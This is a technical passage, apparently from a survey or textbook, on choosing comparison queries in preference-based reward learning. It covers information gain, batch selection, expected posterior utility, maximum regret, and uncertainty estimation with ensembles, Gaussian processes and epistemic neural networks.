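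The 500-to-50 figure overstates the value of the rule itself. The chosen queries came from policies drawn from the posterior, while the random ones came from policies drawn before any answers, so the comparison mixes the effect of choosing pairs with the effect of generating better trajectories. A simpler rule, which drew two policies from the posterior and used them as a query if their behaviour differed enough, helps to separate the two effects. Expected belief change beat this rule only slightly, and not at all on the bicycle task, while taking about ten times as long to compute.

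### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated settings: an abstract linear system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a robot arm that reaches past an obstacle. For each setting, they generated 100 random sets of true weights and 500,000 candidate queries. They simulated answers with occasional mistakes and measured the alignment between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

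Alignment rose faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four settings. The simulated people chose the worse trajectory an average of 2.8 to 3.5 times per run with information gain, and 5.1 to 6.0 times with volume removal. Random queries were almost as easy to answer as those chosen by information gain, so most of this difference comes from the difficulty of volume removal's questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), from largely the same group, reports the same advantage in learning speed.

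People could also answer "about equal". In the model, a person shown two identical trajectories gives this answer 46% of the time. The identical pair then scores 0.64 under volume removal, just below the new maximum of 0.67, so it is no longer the best query. The option improved volume removal considerably, but information gain was still faster.

In the user study, 15 people judged the driving and tossing simulations and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each person ranked the task's features by importance and then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the trajectories apart. They found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, volume removal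 produced significantly more pairs of trajectories that people could not tell apart.

At the end of each simulation, people compared the best trajectories under the utilities each rule had learned. In both simulations, they significantly preferred the one from information gain. This supports information gain more directly than the easiness ratings do, because a rule could produce easy questions and still learn the wrong utility. The study shows that information gain is better than volume removal, but it had no random baseline, so it doesn't show that information gain is better than asking at random.

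### One question at a time

All these rules choose each query as though it were the last. Finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. Bıyık and colleagues justify choosing one query at a time with a guarantee based on diminishing returns, meaning that an answer adds less information on average when other answers have already been collected. If this method asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best sequence, it obtains at least a share 1 − ε of the information that sequence would. For example, it may need 2.3 times as many questions to obtain 90% of the information. With the same number of questions, it is guaranteed at least 63%.

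The same reasoning gives a rule for when to stop. The designer assigns each query a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and the program picks the query with the highest value of

gain − cost

The program stops asking when even the best query has a negative value. The penalty for asking can be the same for every query, or lower for queries that are easier to interpret. In one version, Bıyık and colleagues lowered the penalty when a query's trajectories differed mainly in one feature. In simulations, this stopping rule ended the questions close to the best moment in all four settings.

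Information is measured in bits and a person's time is not, so someone has to decide how many bits a question must be expected to yield to be worth asking. The researchers used 100 simulated people to choose a threshold at which the rule would stop once alignment had levelled off, then tested it on another 100. Measuring alignment requires the true weights, which are unknown for a real person.

They also proved that stopping is optimal exactly when the best question's value is negative. But the proof compares stopping with lists of questions fixed in advance. The loop can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, which can make a question worth asking even when its own value is negative.

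Suppose U₁ has probability 0.99 and U₂ only 0.01. The query with opposite preferences now yields an expected 0.025 bits, because its answer is largely predictable. If each question carries a penalty of 0.03 bits, the program stops asking under the rule. But the surprising answer has an 11% chance of occurring, and it would raise the probability of U₂ to 8%. A second, similar question would then yield an expected 0.18 bits. Asking once, and again only after a surprise, has an expected net value of about 0.01 bits after penalties. The rule misses this gain because it counts only the information in the first answer and ignores whether that answer would make another question worth asking. The guarantee about the best sequence has the same limitation, since its proof also uses a theorem about fixed sets.

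### Why good questions can make a bad batch

Choosing one query at a time is also slow. After every answer, the program must update the posterior and search for the next query while the person waits, and several people can't answer at once. In four simulated tasks, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, measured 36 to 146 seconds per query for one-at-a-time selection and about three seconds for methods that chose ten queries together. The comparison somewhat favours the batch methods, because they chose from a prepared pool of 500,000 queries while the slower method constructed each query from scratch.

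The queries with the highest individual scores don't always make the most informative batch. In the delivery robot example, suppose the weight on bumps could be anywhere between −3.5 and −0.5 and the person makes no mistakes. A query that tests whether the weight is above −2 yields 1 bit, and one that tests whether it is above −2.1 yields 0.997 bits. Together they yield only 1.18 bits, because the two answers differ only if the weight lies in the narrow gap between the thresholds. Queries that test −2.5 and −1.5 yield only 0.92 bits each, but together they yield 1.58 bits because they divide the range into equal thirds.

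In the same example, if the program waits for the first answer, it can split the range at −2 and then split whichever half remains, getting 2 bits from two questions. A fixed batch of two questions yields at most 1.58 bits. Larger batches save more computing time but make each answer less useful.

Finding the best batch exactly is impractical because even if the program first narrows the pool to the 200 highest-scoring queries, there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of them. Bıyık and Sadigh introduced several approximations in 2018. All of them describe a query by the difference between the features of its two trajectories and treat queries with similar differences as redundant. One groups the 200 queries into ten clusters and takes the most central query from each. A refinement discards every query not on the outer edge of the set before clustering, which pushes the selected queries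 further apart. *Successive elimination* finds the two most similar queries, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain.

The 2024 method uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. For two queries with gains *g₁* and *g₂* and a similarity *s* between 0 and 1, the model gives the pair a weight proportional to

g₁² × g₂² × (1 − s²)

Two copies of the same query have similarity *s* = 1 and a weight of zero. With equal gains, a pair with similarity 0.1 has about five times the weight of a pair with similarity 0.9. The program builds the batch by repeatedly adding the query that most increases the weight of the whole set.

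Biyik and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 sets of true weights for each. The simulated people made no mistakes and gave 60 answers, or 90 in the task with the most features. The determinantal method learned the weights fastest in four tasks, and successive elimination was fastest in the fifth. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries did worst overall, although it scored queries by the same information gain as the others. The determinantal method clearly outperformed random queries, which were often redundant. The researchers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, since early answers change the posterior most.

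### When the program is confidently wrong

Information gain is calculated from the program's own beliefs, so a question about a belief that is confident but wrong scores low. In the two-utility example, the value of the same question fell from 0.53 to 0.025 bits when the program became 99% sure of U₁, and it would have fallen just as much if U₂ were true.

A program can become overconfident when a person first demonstrates a task and the program then refines the utility through comparisons. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to the robot's distance from people, and the program can mistake this inattention for a preference. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the program's beliefs before it asks any questions.

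Their method sorts the features into three groups. An earlier technique uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect which relevant features the person neglected, and a language model votes on which features are irrelevant to the task. The program then edits its belief about each group:

- For features that the person taught well, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
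- For irrelevant features, it assumes weights close to zero, more firmly when more of the language model's votes agree.

The selection rule is still information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the rule picks trajectories that differ in them.

The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove or a cup past a laptop, after ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features. They scored each method by the true utility of the trajectories it ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the method with corrected beliefs scored 13.0% higher than ordinary information gain after five answers and 11.3% higher after ten. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features scored lower, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading beliefs about the neglected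 ones.

They also ran the learned behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had ignored the distance to a cat, the arm still carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten answers to questions chosen by ordinary information gain than it did with the corrected method.

The method can also tell the person which feature the robot is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned utility, and the two together improved it most. With explanations, participants also found the questions easier and reported a lower workload. However, the researchers told participants what the robot should care about and gave the program the correct grouping of features, so the study did not test whether the method can detect neglected features from real people's demonstrations.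 When the program made mistakes at that stage in simulation, it discarded good information and needed more answers to recover.

Explanations can also narrow the answers too much. In simulations with one neglected feature, they helped at first, but performance declined as more answers came in. A person who attends only to the distance from the laptop reveals nothing about how to trade that distance against keeping the cup upright. Some participants noticed the same problem. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance.

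## Learning the whole utility or finding the best behaviour

Information gain counts every bit about the utility equally, including bits that would not change what the system does. This is wasteful if the designer only wants the system to behave well, but not if the designer wants a utility that ranks any two trajectories correctly.

The delivery robot shows the difference. Its utility is progress + *w* × bumps, and suppose *w* is equally likely to be anywhere between −3.5 and −0.5. The robot can choose from three trajectories, written as (progress, bumps): *a* = (2, 1), *c* = (4, 2) and *d* = (1, 0). Comparing *a* with *c* splits the range of *w* in half and yields 1 bit. Comparing *c* with *d* splits it at −1.5 and yields 0.92 bits, so a robot that maximises information gain would ask about *a* and *c*. But *a* is never the best of the three. The robot should choose *d* if *w* is below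 −1.5 and *c* if it is above, and only comparing *c* with *d* tells it which case holds. After that comparison its expected utility is 1.33, against 1.25 after comparing *a* with *c*.

### What a question is worth

These two figures are values of *expected posterior utility* (EPU), the utility the system can expect if it hears the answer and then runs the trajectory that looks best:

EPU(a, b) = P(a preferred) × max E[U(t), given that answer] + P(b preferred) × max E[U(t), given that answer]

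Each maximum is taken over all available trajectories *t*, including ones the person did not see. When the query compares *c* and *d*, the person prefers *c* with probability 1/3. If they do, the average weight is −1, which makes *c* worth 2. Otherwise the robot runs *d*, which is worth 1, so the EPU is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.33.

The *expected utility of selection* (EUS) counts only the trajectories in the query. It is the expected utility of whichever one the person prefers:

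EUS(a, b) = P(a preferred) × E[U(a), given that answer] + P(b preferred) × E[U(b), given that answer]

If the person makes no mistakes, this is the average of the larger of the two utilities. EUS can never exceed EPU, because the system could always run the preferred trajectory after the answer.

To see how the measures differ, suppose that two utilities, A and B, are equally likely and the person makes no mistakes. The current best trajectory is worth 3 under either. Trajectory *x* is worth 5 under A and 1 under B, while *y* is worth 3.5 under either. Of two poor trajectories, *z₁* is worth 1 under A and 0 under B, and *z₂* is worth 0 under A and 1 under B.

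| Query | Information gain (bits) | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| *z₁* and *z₂* | 1 | 1.00 | 4.25 |
| *x* and current best | 1 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| *y* and current best | 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Any of the first three queries reveals which utility is correct. The system can then run *x* under A or *y* under B, for an average of 4.25. The three queries therefore score equally on information gain and EPU, but only the one comparing *x* and *y* also gives the person something good to choose. That matters when the system has to carry out both trajectories in the real world, or when it keeps the winner.

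The last two rows concern loops that always query against the current best. The 2016 loop picks the trajectory with the highest expected utility, which is *y*, and the answer gives no information about which utility is correct. A loop that maximises EUS against the current best picks *x* instead. If B is correct, the current best wins and the loop keeps it, although it is worth 3 and *y* is worth 3.5. Fixing one side of the query lowers utility by 0.25 on average until the loop tries *y*.

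### Why the best question is also the best offer

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied systems that recommend products. They found that, under very general assumptions, the best set of products to recommend is also the best set to ask about. The system then doesn't have to choose between showing products the customer will like and showing products that reveal the customer's taste. In the terms used here, a query that maximises EUS also maximises EPU.

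The proof in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) replaces each option in any given query with the trajectory the system would run if the person chose that option. If the system would run *x* after the person chose *z₁* and *y* after they chose *z₂*, the new query is *x* and *y*. The EUS of the new query is at least the EPU of the old one, because a person who picks the better option does at least as well as a system that follows the old answer. No query can therefore have an EPU above the highest EUS, and because a query's EUS never exceeds its EPU, the two maxima are equal.

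This result also saves computation. To calculate EPU, the program must search all the trajectories again for each possible answer, whereas to calculate EUS it only has to consider the two in the query. With a thousand trajectories, finding the best pair using EUS takes about a thousandth of the computation.

The two trajectories with the highest individual scores are not always the best pair to show. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, a laptop buyer is either a video editor who cares only about speed or a traveller who cares only about battery life. Two middling laptops have the highest expected utility, 0.55 each, but offering both gives an EUS of only 0.60. The fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life have an expected utility of 0.525 each, but offering both gives an EUS of 1.00 because each suits one kind of buyer perfectly.

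The result still holds if the person errs at a fixed rate. It weakens only a little under the Bradley–Terry model, where the two maxima can differ by at most 0.279 for a query of two trajectories. A mistake loses utility equal to the gap between the options, but mistakes are rarer when the gap is large. The expected loss is gap / (1 + exp(gap)), which peaks at 0.279 when the gap is 1.279.

If the person in the example above answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, the pair *x* and *y* has both an EUS and an EPU of 4.02. The EPU of the pair *z₁* and *z₂* drops to 3.71, because their utilities differ by only 1 and the person picks the worse one 27% of the time. Comparing *x* with the current best now yields slightly more information than comparing *x* with *y* (0.47 bits versus 0.46), but has a slightly lower EPU (4.01 versus 4.02).

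A more serious weakness is that EPU, like information gain, looks only one answer ahead. Under EPU, a question has no value if its answer alone would not change the system's behaviour. In Viappiani and Boutilier's five-product example with very noisy answers, five of the ten possible pairs have zero value. Information gain still counts partial progress, so it is more useful when the system is far from a decision.

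### APRIL

APRIL, a 2012 method by Akrour and colleagues, brought EUS into the loop for learning behaviour. It searches for the policy whose trajectories have the highest EUS against the current best. Calculating EUS exactly means averaging over all the weights that agree with the answers so far, separately for those that favour the new trajectory and those that favour the current best, which is impractical with many features.

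APRIL instead fits the utility twice for each trajectory it considers. One fit adds the imaginary answer "new over current best" to the record and produces weights *w⁺*. The other adds the opposite answer and produces *w⁻*. Each fit stands in for the average of its group of weights:

score = (1/F⁺) × U⁺(new) + (1/F⁻) × U⁻(current best)

U⁺ and U⁻ are the utilities under the two fits. F⁺ and F⁻ measure how hard it was to satisfy the answers, so their inverses roughly estimate how likely each imaginary answer is. The program averages the score over several runs of each candidate policy. This makes the calculation manageable but gives up the theoretical guarantees of EUS.

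Akrour and colleagues first tested the score on an artificial problem. The program chose among 1,000 random points in spaces of 10 to 100 dimensions, comparing one point at a time with the current best. The score closely matched an estimate of EUS based on 10,000 sampled weights, but random selection caught up as the number of dimensions grew. Both approximations get worse in high dimensions, because a single fit is a poorer substitute for the average and 10,000 samples cover the possible weights more thinly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an exact calculation of EUS would also lose its advantage.

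They then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy in about seven rounds in the mountain-car task and in two rounds in a simulated cancer treatment, where the policy sets the drug dose over 12 months to keep both tumour size and toxicity low. APRIL caught up after about 15 comparisons in both tasks, although it had no expert demonstrations and received only one bit per trajectory. A general-purpose evolutionary search did not catch up in either task.

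Fifteen bits would be very little human input, but the expert's preferences came from a formula. The experiments show that the whole loop works, but how much the selection rule contributed is unknown because neither task had a random baseline.

### Asking about rival best behaviours

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, start from the fact that different weights often lead to the same behaviour. When they drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car, the distances from the true weights were evenly spread, but the resulting paths fell into a few groups, with nearly equal quality within each group. Telling apart two sets of weights in the same group therefore doesn't improve the driving.

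Their rule considers only trajectories that would be optimal under some plausible weights. For two sets of weights *w₁* and *w₂*, with optimal trajectories *t₁* and *t₂*, it calculates

score = P(w₁) × P(w₂) × [regret of running t₂ if w₁ is true + regret of running t₁ if w₂ is true]

and asks about the pair with the highest score. *Regret* is how much worse a trajectory is than the best one available. Wilde and colleagues measure it as a ratio, but differences are easier to follow. In the example with utilities A and B, running *y* when A is true loses 1.5 and running *x* when B is true loses 2.5. The rule therefore asks about *x* and *y*, and it would never show *z₁* or *z₂*, which are not optimal under either utility.

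They compared this rule with the information gain rule of Bıyık and colleagues, using simulated people who sometimes made mistakes. They repeated each ten-question test 200 times. The main measure was *path error*, the relative loss from following the learned path instead of the best one.

- In a driving task with four features, information gain learned more accurate weights, but the two rules produced equally good driving.
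- With more features, maximum regret brought the typical path error close to zero by the eighth question. Information gain made little progress after the sixth and ended with a median error of about 0.05.
- For a mobile robot with 19 weights to learn, maximum regret found the right path in nearly all trials after five questions. Information gain still had an average error of about 0.15 after eight. Both rules learned the weights equally badly.

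So in the robot task, a system can find the best behaviour while still being largely wrong about the utility. The questions were also at least as easy to answer as those chosen by information gain, because trajectories with high regret differ clearly in utility. In the four-feature driving task, simulated people picked the better path 94% of the time, compared with 84% with information gain. Wilde and colleagues did not test the rule on real people.

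The drawback is that the program must find the optimal trajectory for each set of weights it considers. This is easy for a robot planning a route on a map, but when each optimal policy takes hours to train, the program can consider only a few sets.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also works with a limited set of candidate policies, each of which could plausibly be the best. It chooses the query whose answer should reveal most about the differences between their total rewards. If all the candidates visit a state equally often, the reward in that state cannot affect which is best, so the rule ignores it. It also ignores uncertainty about which policy is better when they would do about equally well. Unlike maximum regret, it does not have to show the candidates themselves, which helps when the best policies are hard for a person to compare directly.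 In the example, asking about *z₁* and *z₂* would reveal whether *x* or *y* is better, so if the person makes no mistakes, the rule rates that query and a direct comparison of *x* and *y* equally.

### Letting the designer define what matters

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify which differences between utilities matter. The designer supplies a function *f* that measures how far two utilities agree in practice. The rule picks the query that should leave the remaining plausible utilities in closest agreement:

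score = E[f(U, U′), given the answer]

U and U′ are two independent draws from the posterior after the answer, and the average also covers both possible answers. Once all plausible utilities agree on what the designer cares about, further questions have no value, even if the weights are still uncertain.

In the delivery robot example, let *f* be 1 when two utilities have the same best trajectory and 0 otherwise. Comparing *c* with *d* scores 1, because either answer identifies the best trajectory. Comparing *a* with *c* scores 0.78. If the person prefers *a*, *d* is certainly best, but if the person prefers *c*, *d* still has a one-in-three chance of being best.

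Ellis and colleagues used broader definitions of agreement, such as whether two utilities predict the same answers or rank a set of trajectories in a similar way. The designer can take those trajectories from the setting where the system will be used, even if the questions come from somewhere else. This was the subject of their experiments:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten had a different distribution in the new setting.
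- In a feeding task, simulated people judged one model of robot arm, and the learned utility then had to work on another.
- In a text task, the questions came from a forum about pets' health and the test from a forum about philosophy.

The new rule beat information gain in all three, by as much as 85%. However, only the new rule had examples from the new setting, so the comparison doesn't separate any benefit of the rule itself from the benefit of knowing where the utility will be used. The simulated people's answers agreed with the true utility about 95% of the time, and there was no random baseline.

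### The case for learning the utility everywhere

A designer does not always know where a system will be used. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) argue that this is a reason to learn the utility everywhere. They call a reward *compatible* if it reproduces the person's preferences for every possible pair of trajectories. A reward learned just to find the best policy has to be accurate only in the states that policy visits. If a robot's body or surroundings change, the new best policy may pass through states where the old reward is wrong. A compatible reward still applies, and people can inspect it for mistakes.

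Learning the whole utility takes more questions than finding the best behaviour. Drago and colleagues consider tasks with a fixed number of steps, where each combination of state and action has its own reward at each step. If the person only says which of two trajectories is better and makes no mistakes, learning a compatible reward means sorting all the combinations by reward at every step. With five states and five actions, there are 25 combinations. Finding the best of 25 items takes 24 comparisons, while sorting them takes at least 84 in the worst case. For five steps, sorting takes at least 420 comparisons, or 1,500 if the program has to choose all its questions in advance.

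They also prove that if the program stops even one necessary comparison early, the error in the learned reward can, on some tasks, be as large as the reward's whole range. Two trajectories next to each other in the order may differ by any amount, and without the missing answer the program can't determine which is better. This is a worst case, and the error may be much smaller on an ordinary task.

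When people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the program can estimate the gap in utility between two trajectories by repeating the question. Drago and colleagues conclude that in this setting the most useful comparisons are between trajectories the person finds nearly equal, which seems to contradict the case for easy questions. With 100 answers, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 0.2 when people are evenly split and 1.0 when 99% of them agree. The program can then estimate large gaps by adding up a chain of small ones. A pair of identical trajectories is still useless, because its gap is already known to be zero. But a method that needs many answers to each close question suits a large pool of paid judges better than one person teaching a robot.

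The proofs assume that the program can construct any trajectory for a query, which a real robot can't do. The simulations tested the learned rewards in the same small environments where the program learned them. They confirm that the algorithm finds good policies, but the claim that the rewards transfer to other environments rests on earlier work and on the argument itself.

Wilde and colleagues did measure transfer, by moving the other car in their driving task to new starting positions. When the learned weights were almost exactly right, the path was optimal in every new position, as Drago and colleagues would predict. With larger errors, the accuracy of the weights was a poor predictor of performance in the new positions. Its correlation with that performance was only 0.28, compared with 0.92 for path error in the original position. A system that can ask only a few dozen questions will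 rarely get its weights exactly right, so aiming for good behaviour is usually the better choice even when conditions vary somewhat.

The advantage disappeared when the mobile robot had to travel between new places. Each of its weights applied to one area of the map, so a good route through some areas gave no information about the others. Neither measure predicted how well the robot would do on a new route. Such a robot needs questions about places its current best route never visits. The rule of Ellis and colleagues can select these questions if the designer has examples of future routes. A designer who has no such examples, or who is building a dataset for unforeseeable uses by other developers, has to ask a wider range of questions.

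## Estimating what the system does not know

Whether the aim is to learn the whole utility or only the best behaviour, a selection rule needs an estimate of the system's uncertainty. The examples so far had one or two unknown numbers, so the posterior was easy to calculate. A reward model can have thousands or billions of weights, and nobody can calculate its posterior exactly. An approximation must, in particular, distinguish uncertainty that more answers could reduce from uncertainty that no answer will remove.

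### Two kinds of uncertainty

A system may fail to predict a person's answer because it has not yet learned what the person prefers. More answers would remove this *epistemic* uncertainty. It may also fail because the person finds the two trajectories about equally good and picks almost at random. This *aleatoric* uncertainty remains no matter how many answers the system collects.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between ambiguity and lack of data with a drawing that people label as a rabbit or a duck. A neural network gives each label a probability of 0.5, which could mean that the drawing is ambiguous or that the network has seen too few drawings. Its joint prediction of two people's labels distinguishes these cases. If the drawing is ambiguous, the first label gives no information about the second, and each of the four combinations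 has probability 0.25. If the drawing is clear and the network only lacks data, the first label determines the second, so "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have probability 0.5.

Comparisons allow a similar test. Suppose a system has no information about how often a person would choose *a* over *b*, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It asks the person to choose 100 times, and they pick each option 50 times.

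| Measure | Before any answers | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of *a* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the next answer (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of plausible beliefs that favour *a* | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of the plausible probabilities | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Information gain from the next answer (bits) | 0.28 | 0.007 |

*Uncertainty sampling*, a rule that picks the query with the least predictable answer, gives this pair the highest possible score both times, so it would ask about the pair a 101st time. Counting votes among plausible utilities doesn't help either, because half of them still favour each trajectory, even if only slightly. The measures in the last two rows do show that the system has learned nearly all there is to learn.

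Those two measures can still rank queries differently. Suppose two equally plausible utilities put the probability of choosing *a* at 0.4 and 0.6 on one query, and at 0.8 and 1.0 on another. The spread is the same, but the first query yields 0.03 bits of information and the second 0.11, because answers are noisier when the probability is near 0.5.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tried three rules for selecting queries with five ways of estimating uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random queries with all five estimation methods. Disagreement, measured by votes, came second, and choosing the query with the least predictable answer came last.

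### Sampling the weights

When utility is a weighted sum of features, the program can represent the posterior by a large sample of weights. It usually draws the sample by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is a random walk. At each step, the program proposes a small random change to its current weights. If the new weights are more probable given the answers, it moves to them. If they are half as probable, it moves with probability one half, and likewise for other ratios. Over a long walk, the program visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

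Each sampled set of weights predicts the answer to any query. With M samples, the information gain is approximately

gain ≈ (1/M) Σ P(answer, given w) × log₂ [P(answer, given w) / average P(answer)]

where the sum covers both answers and all the samples. Two samples that predict 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53 bits, as in the earlier two-utility example. Scoring a query is cheap, since each prediction only requires multiplying the weights by the difference in features. Most of the cost lies in the walk, which the program must repeat or extend after every answer, and which takes longer to cover the possibilities as features are added.

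A walk that is too short can miss plausible weights and make the system overconfident. A problem that is harder to fix occurs when the person's utility is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. With more answers, the posterior narrows around the best available weighted sum, and the samples cluster more tightly around a utility that is wrong.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces the weighted sum with a looser assumption, that trajectories with similar features have similar utilities. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* measures similarity with a version of the formula

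k(a, b) = exp(−θ × squared distance between the features of a and b)

The result is 1 for identical trajectories and close to 0 for very different ones. It determines how much learning about one trajectory's utility changes the estimate of the other's. The method also fixes the utility of one reference point at zero, because comparisons only provide information about differences in utility.

To update its beliefs, the program first finds the utilities that best balance fitting the answers against varying smoothly. It then measures how quickly the fit worsens around that solution and approximates the true posterior with a bell curve of the same curvature, a method called the Laplace approximation. Finally, it uses the similarity formula to extend the estimates to trajectories that nobody has compared.

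For any pair, the uncertainty about the gap in utility is

g = Var(U(a)) + Var(U(b)) − 2 Cov(U(a), U(b))

Suppose two trajectories have the same expected utility, each with a variance of 1, and the noise in the person's choices is set to 1. If the trajectories are unrelated, g is 2, and the method's formula gives a gain of 0.41 bits. If their covariance is 0.9, g is 0.2 and the gain is 0.08 bits. If they are identical, g and the gain are both zero. The predicted probability that the person chooses the first trajectory is 0.5 in all three cases. As answers about a pair accumulate, g shrinks while the noise setting stays the same, so the system becomes less likely to ask about a pair that the person finds equal.

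The researchers tested the method with ten people who taught a robot arm a form of mini-golf. Each person secretly assigned scores to eight targets. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot. A linear utility, which is a weighted sum of those two numbers, is always highest at a corner of the robot's range, so it can never favour a target in the middle. After 15 chosen questions, the Gaussian process correctly predicted an average of 74% of each person's answers to new questions. The linear utility with chosen questions and the Gaussian process with random questions both reached 62%. These figures come from only five test questions per person. On a nine-point scale, people rated the final shots 6.9 for the Gaussian process with chosen questions, 3.4 for the linear utility and 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions. The random condition used the same utility model,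 so the gap between 6.9 and 5.1 reflects the choice of questions.

Chosen questions also did better than random ones in simulations of driving and of tossing an object into a basket, but according to the same study, the result depends on the test set. Most randomly generated trajectories are dull, such as a car creeping back and forth. When these dominate the test set, random questions can look as good as chosen ones or better, because they mostly concern the same dull behaviour.

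Gaussian processes suit small problems. *N* answers require a table of 2N × 2N entries, and the computation needed to solve it grows roughly with the cube of *N*. The method also needs a short list of well-designed features. If θ is too small, the program treats distant trajectories as similar and becomes overconfident about behaviour it has never queried. With a sensible θ, its uncertainty returns to the starting level far from the data, which generally does not happen with neural networks.

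### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. Each starts from different random weights and often trains on a different random sample of the answers. The models should agree where the answers determine the utility and differ elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to choose which questions to ask in games and simulated robot tasks, with mixed results.

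An ensemble needs no new mathematics, but five models take about five times as much compute to train and five times as much storage as one. Osband and colleagues note that practical ensembles often have ten members or fewer, which is a small sample of the possible utilities. Ensembles are overconfident whenever their members make the same mistake.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used an ensemble of reward models to choose comparisons for a fine-tuned language model. They knew of no earlier attempt to do this. Their main reward models had 417 million weights, small even by the standards of the time, and learned which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. Each member of the ensemble began as a copy of the same language model, already trained to predict text. They replaced its final layer with a randomly initialized one that output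 a score, then trained the whole network on comparisons. For each member, a coin flip decided whether a given comparison counted double or not at all.

The program drew 16 existing comparisons at random, revealed the human answer to the one its rule ranked highest, and repeated this until it had 4,096 answers. Three rules competed with random choice:

- Uncertainty sampling picked the pair with the least predictable answer.
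- Thompson sampling picked one ensemble member at random and took the data point to which that member gave the highest reward.
- The variance rule picked the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities differed most.

None of the selection rules significantly beat random choice. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because noise varied greatly from pair to pair, so the rule selected pairs that people disagreed about. The variance rule should avoid this problem, so its failure needs another explanation.

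To find one, they trained a reward model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. They could then calculate each ensemble's error exactly and check whether its members disagreed more where the error was larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, though: when they gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. So the ensembles estimated fairly well how unpredictable answers were overall, but their disagreement was a poor guide to which predictions could be improved.

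The experiment may understate how much choosing questions can help, because the program could only choose among 16 existing pairs at a time, and random questions may already work well on a task as narrow as summarisation. But the low correlation is direct evidence that the uncertainty estimates are unreliable, whatever rule uses them.

### Why fine-tuned copies agree

Gleave and Irving blamed the shared pretrained model. Pretraining gives a network an internal description of text, and fine-tuning adjusts that description only modestly. This is why fine-tuning needs so few comparisons, and also why the members of an ensemble resemble one another. If the pretrained model barely distinguishes an accurate summary from a fluent but false one, every copy has the same weakness. Changing the final layer lets each copy weight the existing features differently, but is unlikely to add new ones.

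Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each set were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons.

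The researchers next let one reward model pick the best of several responses and had the other models score its choice. Models from the same pretraining run gave it higher scores than models from different runs. Given 16 responses, two models from different runs picked different winners more than half the time. The gap persisted up to the largest size, three billion weights. So sharing a pretrained model hides uncertainty, as Gleave and Irving had guessed. The experiment didn't involve choosing questions, so it doesn't show whether separate pretraining would have fixed Gleave and Irving's active loop.

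Separate pretraining also takes a lot of compute, and ensembles of five separately pretrained models still shared some errors, such as rewarding the habit of formatting far too many answers as lists. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

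### Epistemic neural networks

An *epistemic neural network* takes the trajectory or image as input, along with a random number or list of numbers *z*, called the index. Each value of *z* selects one plausible version of the network's predictions. If the output changes with *z*, the network is uncertain in a way that more data could resolve. As *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) points out, an ordinary ensemble fits this description, with *z* specifying which member to use.

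Osband and colleagues proposed a cheaper version. They attach a small network, the *epinet*, to a large one:

output(x, z) = large network(x) + trained part(x, z) + fixed random part(x, z)

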